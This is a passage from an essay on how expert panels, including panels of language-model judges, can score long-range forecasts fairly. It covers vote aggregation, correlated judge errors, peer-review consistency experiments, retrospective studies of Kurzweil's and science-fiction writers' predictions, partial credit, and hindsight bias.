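**A chair** is useful when a panel is small or can't reach agreement. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators independently answered questions about each patient's records, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements after seeing both answers side by side with the evidence each annotator had selected. The haematologist also recorded whether each disagreement would have mattered clinically. This gives a clear verdict and a useful record of why people disagreed, but one person decides all the hardest questions. The chair may also be unable to decide. The myeloma researchers dropped such cases, whereas one cardiovascular study in Bertens and colleagues' review counted the disease as absent when its panel couldn't agree. In forecasting, a default of "no" would favour whoever had given low probabilities.

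**Dawid and Skene's model**, published in 1979, gives more weight to judges who seem more accurate. It needs a set of questions that the same judges have all answered, and works in a loop:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each judge wrongly says yes and wrongly says no.
3. Use the error rates to work out new probabilities for the right answers.
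4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose that, by the model's estimates, the three yes voters are lenient. Each says yes 90% of the time when yes is right, but also 50% of the time when no is right. The two no voters are stricter, and each says yes 80% of the time when yes is right and 10% of the time when no is right. The observed votes then have a probability of 0.9³ × 0.2² = 0.029 if the right answer is yes and 0.5³ × 0.9² = 0.101 if it is no. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the probability of yes is 0.029 / (0.029 + 0.101) = 22%. The two no votes outweigh the three yes votes because the no voters rarely reject a true claim, while the yes voters accept half of all false ones.

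This is a sensible way to handle factual mistakes if the judges have answered enough questions to reveal their habits. It makes much less sense when judges have different standards. The model would treat the judge who won't accept one bad contract in 200 as often wrong, even though the question may have no right answer.

### The case for using the whole spread of votes

If the judges split because the question was vague or their standards differed, "60% of experts say yes" describes the outcome better than "yes". The last two rules in the table keep that information. They also make scores less sensitive to a single vote. If one yes voter had voted no, the 90% forecast's score would have gone from 0.01 to 0.81 under majority vote, but only from 0.09 to 0.25 under the mean.

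The two rules always rank forecasters the same way on the same questions. If v is the share of yes votes, the average score against individual votes is the score against the mean plus v(1 − v). That added term is 0.24 here, whatever the forecast. Under both rules, forecasters do best by reporting the share of yes votes they expect. The organiser has to tell them this to avoid repeating the confusion over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 2030 question.

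The argument for these rules is much weaker when the judges disagree about facts. If the right answer is clearly yes and two judges missed the decisive trial, the 90% forecaster was right to be confident, but scoring against the mean verdict penalises it for what they didn't know. The organiser should show those two judges the trial and let them vote again.

A forecast that 60% of the votes will be yes can also hide a difference between forecasters. One may be certain that the panel will split three to two, while another sees a 60% chance of a unanimous yes and a 40% chance of a unanimous no. To tell them apart, the organiser can ask for a probability for each possible number of yes votes, from zero to five, and add up the squared errors. After a three-to-two yes vote, the first forecaster scores 0 and the second scores 0.6² + 0.4² + 1² = 1.52. Few people would want to fill in six probabilities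 for every question, but a machine forecaster can do it easily.

### Why a bigger panel helps less than it seems

Adding judges can help resolve a narrow vote, but the more strongly the judges' errors are correlated, the less it helps.

Suppose one judge's error has variance σ². The average of n independent judges has an error variance of σ²/n. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r, the variance is instead σ²[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. That is what one would get from

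n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent judges. At r = 0.3, 10 judges are worth 2.7 independent ones and 300 are worth 3.3. No panel, however large, can be worth more than 1/r, which is 3.33. If the organiser could find 10 judges whose errors had a correlation of only 0.1, they would be worth 5.3, considerably more than the 300.

The best measurements of how much judges' errors overlap come from AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 9% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on about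 0.02% of their unanimous answers.

Other researchers have found much the same. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family or prompt style didn't eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel still did better than any single member. In Kohli's tests, by contrast, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel.

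Dawid and Skene's model doesn't solve this problem, because it also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. On Kohli's main dataset it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

People seem to make more varied mistakes. Kohli estimates that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. This is probably an overestimate, because the majority answer of the same people was treated as correct, so any mistake that most of them made was not counted as a mistake. The errors of a panel of AI experts could be more or less correlated than this, and an organiser can measure the correlation only on check questions with known answers.

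### Would a second panel agree?

The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, have twice had two committees judge the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. They chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions, divided the reviewers at random into two groups, and divided the senior reviewers by hand so that each committee covered every subject. Each paper had at least three reviewers on each committee, and its authors replied separately to both sets of reviews. The results for the 166 papers that completed the process were:

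| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Most of the agreement on the other 74% was agreement to reject, and kappa is only 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted 25% disagreement and Lawrence 20%, and the median prediction on a public forecasting site was around 30%.

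*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports on the larger 2021 experiment. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. Kappa was 0.34, and again about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been rerun. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores to estimate the disagreement rate at ICLR, another large conference, from 2017 to 2025. The estimates were between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend, although the method seems to understate disagreement somewhat.

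Cortes and Lawrence estimated that how strict or lenient reviewers were in general explained about 9% of the variation in the 2014 scores. They attributed the rest almost equally to quality that reviewers agreed on and to opinions particular to one reviewer. Correcting for strict and lenient judges would therefore have removed little of the disagreement.

In both peer review and forecast judging, small groups of busy experts apply loose criteria with no ground truth. Asking whether a paper is novel enough is similar to asking whether AI's contribution was essential. But conferences accept only a limited share of papers, so reviewers have to choose among many similar ones, and many of those decisions could go either way. Different papers also get different reviewers, while one forecasting panel can judge every question. Forecasting panels should agree more often than peer reviewers on questions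 with a clear threshold and plenty of evidence. On questions about what was "essential" or "rapid", disagreement of 20–25% between panels seems a reasonable first guess.

If two panels err independently, each at the same rate e in both directions, they will disagree on a share 2e(1 − e) of questions. Disagreement of 23% then implies that each panel is wrong about 13% of the time, enough to reverse the ranking of forecasters unless the organiser corrects for it. The error rate would be higher if the panels shared mistakes. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct.

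Larger panels would agree with each other more often. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several studies in which two reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of only about 0.2. At that level, the average scores of two panels of five would have a correlation of 0.56, and those of two panels of twenty, 0.83. But some of this agreement will come from shared mistakes, so enlarging the panels will make their verdicts repeatable faster than it makes them accurate.

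Some panels agree closely. The same review cites a study with a reliability of 0.80, and *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers of European research grants, even before they met, perhaps partly because the proposals were of high quality. It is hard to tell in advance which judges will agree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that most effects of reviewers' backgrounds and application type were small. So an organiser will probably learn more from testing judges' agreement directly than from reading their CVs.

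Such a test needn't double the work. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a middle ear disorder, divided six experts into two panels of three. Each panel diagnosed its own share of the patients, and both diagnosed a random subgroup of 20. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, since an observed disagreement rate of 23% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 100 shared questions, the standard error would be about 4 points.

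### What a panel should publish

Medical researchers often don't report how much their panels disagree. Only 17 of the 81 studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed gave a kappa or an agreement percentage, and only 29 explained how they handled disagreements. Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues (2025) report in *The LEADING guideline* that most of the 30 more recent papers they checked still didn't give the agreement between judges or panels. Under the guideline, researchers should report whether the experts first judged each case independently, how well they agreed, and how they settled their differences, including any problems such as an imbalance of power within the panel.

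A forecasting panel should publish each judge's votes from before and after any discussion, using codes instead of names if that would make judges more candid. Each judge should also give a confidence level and a short reason, specific enough to show whether the judges disagreed about the facts, the meaning of the question or the standards to apply. For example, "The system can't meet clients" would show how a judge had read the question about junior lawyers.

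The organiser should also report the counts of yes and no verdicts, an agreement statistic, and how often a second panel disagreed with the first on a random sample of questions. They should calculate the main scores by the rule they announced in advance, but anyone with the individual votes can check whether another rule would have produced a different winner.

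## Vague forecasts and partial truths: how panels judged past long-range predictions

Researchers have already tried something close to the panel procedure on decades-old predictions. They collected forecasts from books, articles and reports and asked assessors which had come true. The forecasters were all human, and hardly any gave probabilities, but these studies are the closest evidence there is on how a later panel would handle forecasts that are vague or only partly right.

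### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, an army planning project and a novel. Ten senior scientists, all civilian employees of the US Army, independently marked the forecasts on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with intermediate marks for "somewhat", "half" and "mostly" true. They could skip forecasts outside their expertise, so each forecast received between 4 and 10 marks, for a total of 637.

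Kott and Perconti reported the accuracy of these forecasts in three ways. The average score was 0.76. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) scored at least 0.5, and 72 (89%) concerned an area where research had advanced significantly and was still attracting investment. The last measure is very generous. A 1990s forecast of commercial fusion power by 2020 would have met it, because researchers had made progress and governments were still funding the research.

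The paper's significance tests contain a fourth figure, the 59 statements (73%) that scored above 0.5. Counting the seven half-true statements, which scored exactly 0.5, as successes raises the success rate to 81%. In the study's main comparison, forecasts about information technology, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. The p-value for the difference is 0.004 if half-true statements count as successes and 0.035 if they don't.

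### What the researchers decided before anyone voted

Before the scientists marked anything, Kott and Perconti left out publications with no clear date, including a 1992 report they considered prescient. They also left out statements too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", and those that nobody could check without secret information. The 76% success rate therefore covers only forecasts clear enough to judge, and we don't know how the vaguer ones would have done.

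Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' qualifiers. If someone wrote that a technology might possibly be available by 2020, provided that research went well, the assessors saw a flat statement that it would be available. This changes what the score measures. Suppose "possibly" meant a 30% chance. If the technology appeared, the forecaster's Brier score would be a poor 0.49, but Kott and Perconti would record a complete success. If it didn't appear, the Brier score would be a good 0.09, but they would record a failure. They acknowledge that they had to ignore the long discussion of uncertainties in the book among their sources.

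They counted a technology as "available" if it had reached level 8 on the US Defense Department's scale of technology readiness, which means that somebody has built the actual system and qualified it through tests. A system also counted if it was on sale or in experimental use, in any technologically developed country. They didn't test for adoption because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, so adoption partly depends on wars and politics. That is sensible, but it makes a forecast easier to fulfill than if soldiers had to be using the weapon widely.

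Some of the statements contradicted each other, so they could not all be entirely true. For example, one said that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship, and another said that such guns would not be available on any ground or air platform.

After the marking, Kott and Perconti settled disagreements themselves. They took the prevailing mark, but gave extra weight to the assessors who knew most about the subject and to clear published evidence. For a forecast about combat aircraft with tilting rotors, for example, they print six marks of 0.5 and one of 0. The prevailing mark of 0.5 just counts as a success in the 81% figure, though the average of 0.43 wouldn't.

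The judging also came too early. The paper dates from 2018, and a system still in development then could have passed its tests by 2020. Early judging makes forecasts that something will happen look worse than they are and forecasts that something won't happen look better, such as one on the list that ruled out laser weapons on vehicles and aircraft. An organiser who convenes a panel before the deadline should treat every "not yet" as provisional.

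### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999, with predictions for 2009, 2019 and later dates. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked through the list in random order, marking statements true, weakly true, weakly false, false or "cannot decide". One marked all 172, and another marked only 10.

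*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that 42% of the 531 marks were true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false, and 11% "cannot decide". A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher. Of its marks, 30% were true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*.

Both groups judged the same book, but the Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to mark and could add a second opinion beside someone else's. They also weren't given two of the first group's instructions, including one to judge each statement without regard to its neighbours. Armstrong and colleagues consider the volunteer exercise less rigorous for these reasons. Still, the two results differed by 12 percentage points, which an organiser who had run only one exercise could not have known.

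Kurzweil's own count was 102 correct out of 108, or 94%. There are several reasons why it is so much higher.

Armstrong counted 172 statements where Kurzweil counted 108. One passage said that intelligent roads were in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads were still mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. The passage therefore scored 50%, although as a whole it reads like a wrong prediction about intelligent roads followed by a safe remark about local ones.

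In that case the splitting helped Kurzweil, but it can also hurt a forecaster. Suppose someone makes ten predictions and seven come true. If each of the three failures came with three further details that depended on it, and the successes came with none, a panel that marks every detail separately will find 7 correct out of 19, and the success rate will fall from 70% to 37%. This will often happen to people who write most about their boldest ideas.

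**Kurzweil used words differently.** He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that few people carried that many in 2010, even if music players and credit cards with chips count as computers. He also defended a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common, though they were a niche product. One market survey projected that even by 2015 they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest.

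In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. If that meant that smartphones and other small devices would take over some of their functions, the forecast was arguably true already, because people were carrying such devices when he made it. This suggests that a panel should reject, or give no credit for, any reading that would have made a forecast true on the day it was made.

**He allowed for late arrivals.** He counted 13 of his 102 successes as only "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. Without those, his score would have been 89 out of 108, or 82%, so lateness explains only a small part of the gap. Armstrong also allowed for lateness by telling assessors to count anything that was true by 2011.

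Kurzweil, who was judging his own predictions, was more charitable than Armstrong's volunteers. Their written instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. They were to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. But they weren't to penalise obvious predictions, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as true.

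A commenter suggested showing the assessors Kurzweil's defence of each prediction and seeing how many changed their marks. That would show how much of the gap came from assessors who had never heard of three-dimensional chips, and how much from those who knew the sales figures but didn't think 6% was "common".

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in the spring of 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. The 34 assessors, 24 of whom judged every statement, gave 3,078 marks. About 24% of the marks were true or weakly true and 10% were "cannot decide". Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, puts the share marked flatly false at 52%.

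The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, and they marked all five false. Most of these were about virtual reality, such as the claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images. The assessors disagreed most about the claim that computation would be everywhere, so a student's lack of a computer would rarely be an issue. They probably disagreed because "everywhere" and "rarely" are vague.

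Armstrong had asked the assessors to judge the predictions against the world of 2019, not the world at the time of the assessment. This mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019 but looked true a few months later, when the pandemic closed offices and schools. A panel that meets a little after the forecast date needs the same instruction, and its members need to be able to remember what things were like on that date.

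The percentages are shares of all the marks, not of the statements. About 12% of the marks were "true", but if the marks for each statement are averaged, with 1 for true and 5 for false, only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) have an average closer to "true" than to "weakly true". A few sceptics are enough to pull a statement out of the top category. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees "12% true" will probably assume, wrongly, that the panel found 12 or 13 of the predictions true.

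### From 14% to 80%

Other researchers have found very different success rates. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), whose study Kott and Perconti summarise, took 18 scenarios about mental health care from 1981 and checked them thirty years later. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts over a range of time horizons.

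| Study | Horizon | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | A tested system existed by the target date, with partial credit | 76% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | The scenario occurred, or failed to occur, as predicted | 72% |
| Albright | 33 years | The judges' average rating was "Okay" or better | About 45% (80% for computers and communications) |
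| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

Much of the range probably comes from the different scoring rules in the third column rather than from forecasters' skill. Fye and colleagues defined "close" as within 30% of the forecast's horizon, so if someone predicted in 1990 that a technology would arrive in 2010, it had to arrive between 2004 and 2016. If it arrived in 2000, the forecast would have failed, but under Kott and Perconti's rule it would have been a complete success because the technology existed by the deadline. The two studies also covered different forecasts, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 14% and 76% would remain under a single rule.

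Albright's rule has a less obvious quirk. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the judges' five ratings:

1. "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true
2. "Okay", for a good prediction that had come true
3. "Not Yet"
4. "Oops", for one that was just wrong
5. "What?", as in what were they thinking

A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. Suppose seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet". The average is 17/8 = 2.125, so the forecast counts as inaccurate even though seven judges think it came true. If one of the seven is impressed enough to say "Bingo" instead, the average drops to exactly 2 and the forecast counts as accurate. The scale combines whether a forecast came true with how clever it was. A majority vote only on whether each forecast came true would probably have given Kahn and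 Wiener more than 45%.

Even so, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser concludes that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen. If they had given each a 90% chance and 45% had come true, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. This comparison depends on how we interpret their remark that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They could easily have avoided the ambiguity by writing down probabilities in 1967.

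A success rate is little evidence of skill without a baseline. Parente and Anderson-Parente's forecasters had to say yes to nine scenarios and no to the other nine, so random guessing would get about half right. They got 13 out of 18. Random guessing would do that well or better about one time in twenty, so their result is modest evidence of skill. For the other studies in the table, nobody knows how an ordinary well-informed person would have done on the same forecasts.

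Forecasts about the consequences of a technology seem to be less accurate than forecasts about the technology itself. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found this in predictions Americans made over those fifty years. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were "in the process of fulfilment", a category nearly as generous as Kott and Perconti's 89% measure. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy.

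### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of the writers' non-fiction and had contractors mark each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. This meant that Arb supplied part of those forecasts itself.

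Some predictions were impressive. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

Karnofsky calculated the success rates by leaving out the middle category. He concluded that the three had done fine overall, and that Asimov was the most impressive because his predictions were detailed and not obvious. A stricter reader could count the near misses in the middle category as misses. The table shows how that would change the success rates for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

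| Ambiguous predictions and near misses | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Counted as wrong | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Given half credit | 45% | 47% | 34% |
| Counted as right | 56% | 54% | 39% |

Clarke beats Asimov under the first three rules and loses under the fourth. The choice of rule matters more in small samples. On difficult, dated predictions about technology, Asimov has 5 right, 1 wrong and 4 in the middle category. He scores 83% if those 4 are left out and 50% if they count as wrong.

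Some of the "right" answers are doubtful too. One is the question of whether computers would make sport too predictable to be interesting or leave it unpredictable enough. No outcome in sport could have proved that question wrong, so it shouldn't have been on the list.

People can also reach opposite conclusions about the same predictions. In 1997 a critic named Rye went through Heinlein's predictions for 2000 and found them laughably inaccurate. *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* goes through them again in the same format and finds them, on the whole, "both bold and accurate". A panel of Heinlein's admirers and detractors would judge the predictions poorly unless its members first agreed on what each one meant.

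Language models can now do some of this work, but it still requires judgment. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had models find and score the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. OpenAI's GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions across runs, and the more consistent o1 found between 12 and 17. In a representative run, ten predictions matched Arb's, and seven of those got the same score. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be more consistent. But part of the variation comes from the text, because a paragraph about space stations and a return to the Moon has no single correct number of predictions.

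### Partial credit

Kott and Perconti gave half-true forecasts half marks. They found this easy to apply, and 71 of the 81 forecasts still scored exactly 0 or 1. Giving half marks also seems fairer than failing a forecast that got most things right.

Partial credit is harder to combine with probabilities because the forecaster has to know about it in advance. Suppose a question asks whether household robots will be able to clean and cook by 2035. A machine forecaster assigns a 90% chance to cleaning and a 60% chance to cooking, and treats the two as independent. If the panel says yes only when robots can do both, the best forecast is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. If the panel gives half a point for each, the best forecast is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75%. A panel that introduces partial credit in 2035 will therefore penalize a system that correctly answered 54% to the original question.

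Asking about cleaning and cooking separately is usually better, and it also shows the organiser which of the two the system misjudged. This doesn't work for qualities that have no obvious parts, such as whether a novel is good, so some questions will still need a scale. The organiser should describe the points on the scale before anyone forecasts. Otherwise one judge will rate a forecast "mostly true" and another will rate the same forecast "half true".

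### When the judges can't decide

Some forecasts are too vague to score even on a generous scale. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast predicted "reliable" weather forecasts without specifying how often they had to be right.

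A "cannot decide" option keeps judges from guessing in such cases, but organisers shouldn't put it in the middle of a scale from true to false. Armstrong did this, so a 3 on his scale meant the assessor couldn't tell, whereas a 0.5 on Kott and Perconti's scale meant the forecast was half true. Averaging the scores counts both as moderate successes, although an assessor who can't tell has provided no evidence of success.

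Judges may also choose "cannot decide" when the facts are clear. In the 2019 exercise, they chose it most often for the statement that the brain is now fully recognised to contain many specialised regions. Scientists had known that long before 1999, so some judges may have wondered whether it was a prediction. If judges give short written reasons for their verdicts, the organiser can spot such objections.

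The organiser usually annuls the undecided questions, which means leaving them out of the score. This often biases the score, because it can be easier to confirm that something happened than that it didn't. One working example proves that a technology exists, but a panel that finds none can't always rule out that a company has kept one secret.

Suppose a system gives a 30% chance to each of 100 events, and 30 of them happen. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Now suppose the panel confirms all 30 events that happened but can rule out only 30 of the 70 that didn't. If the organiser annuls the other 40, half of the remaining 60 events happened, and the system's score worsens to 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29. A rival that gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25 in both cases, so annulment puts the worse forecaster ahead.

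The organiser can check for this by scoring all 40 annulled questions as no, then all 40 as yes. The system's score is 0.21 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. That range includes the rival's 0.25, so the panel's verdicts don't show which forecaster was better.

### Disputed outcomes and near misses

Tetlock faced similar complaints from the experts in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and he adjusted scores for disputed outcomes and near misses. His questions left less room for argument than most. According to Open Philanthropy, their possible answers covered every outcome without overlapping, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget.

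The simplest way to handle a disputed question is to calculate the score under each possible answer, as Tetlock and colleagues did with the contested borders in their 25-year study. If a forecaster gave 90% on each of 20 questions and 3 of them are in dispute, the average Brier score can change by as much as 0.12. A panel with many disputes will get a range of scores too wide to be useful, unless the forecasters it is comparing gave similar answers to those questions.

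Near misses are harder to treat fairly. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a technology will exist by the end of 2030, and it appears in March 2031. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64, but it improves to 0.09 if the panel records the outcome as 0.5 instead of 0 because the technology was only three months late. A rival who said 20% was right about the deadline, but their score worsens from 0.04 to 0.09, so the two forecasters tie.

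Forecasters have an incentive to point out when a failed prediction nearly came true, but not when a successful one nearly failed. If the panel considers near misses only when someone asks, every adjustment will favour the forecasters, and those who argue most will gain most. To avoid this, the panel would have to examine narrow successes just as carefully. If the technology had appeared in October 2030, for example, the outcome should arguably have been 0.5 as well.

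For dates, the organiser can avoid this problem by asking for a probability at each of several deadlines. Suppose the first forecaster gives 80% by the end of 2030, 90% by the end of 2032 and 95% by the end of 2035, while the rival gives 20%, 30% and 40%. Suppose also that the technology appears in March 2031.

| Deadline | Outcome | First forecaster's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | No | 0.64 | 0.04 |
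| End of 2032 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| End of 2035 | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The first forecaster wins because they were much closer to the right date, and no judge had to decide whether three months was a near miss. The organiser has to pick the deadlines before anyone answers, because the choice affects the results.

### Numbers and stories from machine forecasters

A machine forecaster that gives probabilities for a fixed list of questions avoids several of these problems. Nobody has to guess whether "possibly" meant 30% or 70%, or decide how many predictions a paragraph contains. The organiser can also put the same questions to a much weaker model on the same day to get the baseline that Kurzweil's 42% lacks.

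A fixed list of questions also reveals some of the developments that a forecaster failed to expect. Kott and Perconti couldn't count military technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them, and they regarded this as a serious limitation. If a machine forecaster gives a listed technology a 3% chance and it appears, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94. This works only for technologies that the question writers thought to include.

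Exact probabilities don't make a vague question clearer. If the question is whether computers in clothing will be "common", an answer of 85% doesn't define "common", and the panel will have the same argument Kurzweil had with his critics. When a system answers, the organiser can at least ask it about borderline cases, such as whether a chip in a jacket's security tag counts as a computer, and store the replies. If the replies differ between systems, the question needs rewording.

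Almost all the old difficulties return when a machine forecaster writes a story about the future instead. Suppose someone asks a system to describe the economy of 2035 and gets five pages full of phrases like "increasingly" and "could become". A panel would have to split the text into claims, decide which ones were meant seriously, and guess how confident the system was. If ten independent claims each have a 90% chance of being right, the story has a 35% chance of being entirely correct. One panel could fairly call it a failure while another could call it 90% accurate.

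The organiser can prevent much of this by having the system list the claims in its story right after writing it, with a probability and a deadline for each. Waiting until 2035 to make the list would be a mistake, because whoever makes it then will know which claims came true.

The organiser also has to keep every story the system wrote. Heinlein predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so he could cite one prediction or the other whatever happened. A language model can write a thousand different futures in an afternoon, and one of them will look remarkably accurate by 2035. The organiser should therefore choose which stories the panel will judge before anyone knows the outcomes, picking at random if there are too many to judge.

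## Hindsight bias in the judges

A panel that meets in 2036 to judge a forecast from 2026 knows how things turned out. The organiser wants the panel to have that knowledge, but it also makes the outcome look more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. The bias does little harm if the judges only have to say what happened, but much more if they have to say what somebody should have expected.

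### The first experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel. In the first, students read a 150-word passage about an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the supposed result: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Everyone then estimated how likely each result had been, given the facts in the passage.

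Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. False reports also raised estimates. Students who didn't know the result gave a Gurkha victory a 21% chance, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In every one, the students who read that a result had happened rated it likelier than those who didn't know the result, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

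The result also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this fact 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the result. The reported result still gained 9.2 points, which wasn't significantly less than in the first experiment. In the third, 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the result, and the reported result gained 8.7 points. Telling judges to ignore what they know therefore seems to achieve very little.

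People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this using President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those probabilities. For events they thought had happened, about three quarters of the students usually remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. According to the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students remembered a 30% forecast as about 65% if they thought the event had happened, and 26% if not.

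The bias was weaker for events that students thought hadn't happened, with only 57% of students mostly erring in the expected direction. For events they thought had happened, 67% of students showed the bias when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% did after several months. Panels judging long-range forecasts will meet years after the forecasts were made.

### How large the bias is, and whether experts escape it

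FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat these experiments. One from 2021 with 890 participants succeeded, and two more recent ones failed.

Two meta-analyses leave little doubt that the bias exists. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know the outcome will give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50% if there were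 no bias.

Both meta-analyses found especially large effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Panels judge real events, so their bias may be somewhat smaller than the average. But even a small bias is a problem, because every judge knows the outcome and errs in the same direction, so adding judges won't reduce it.

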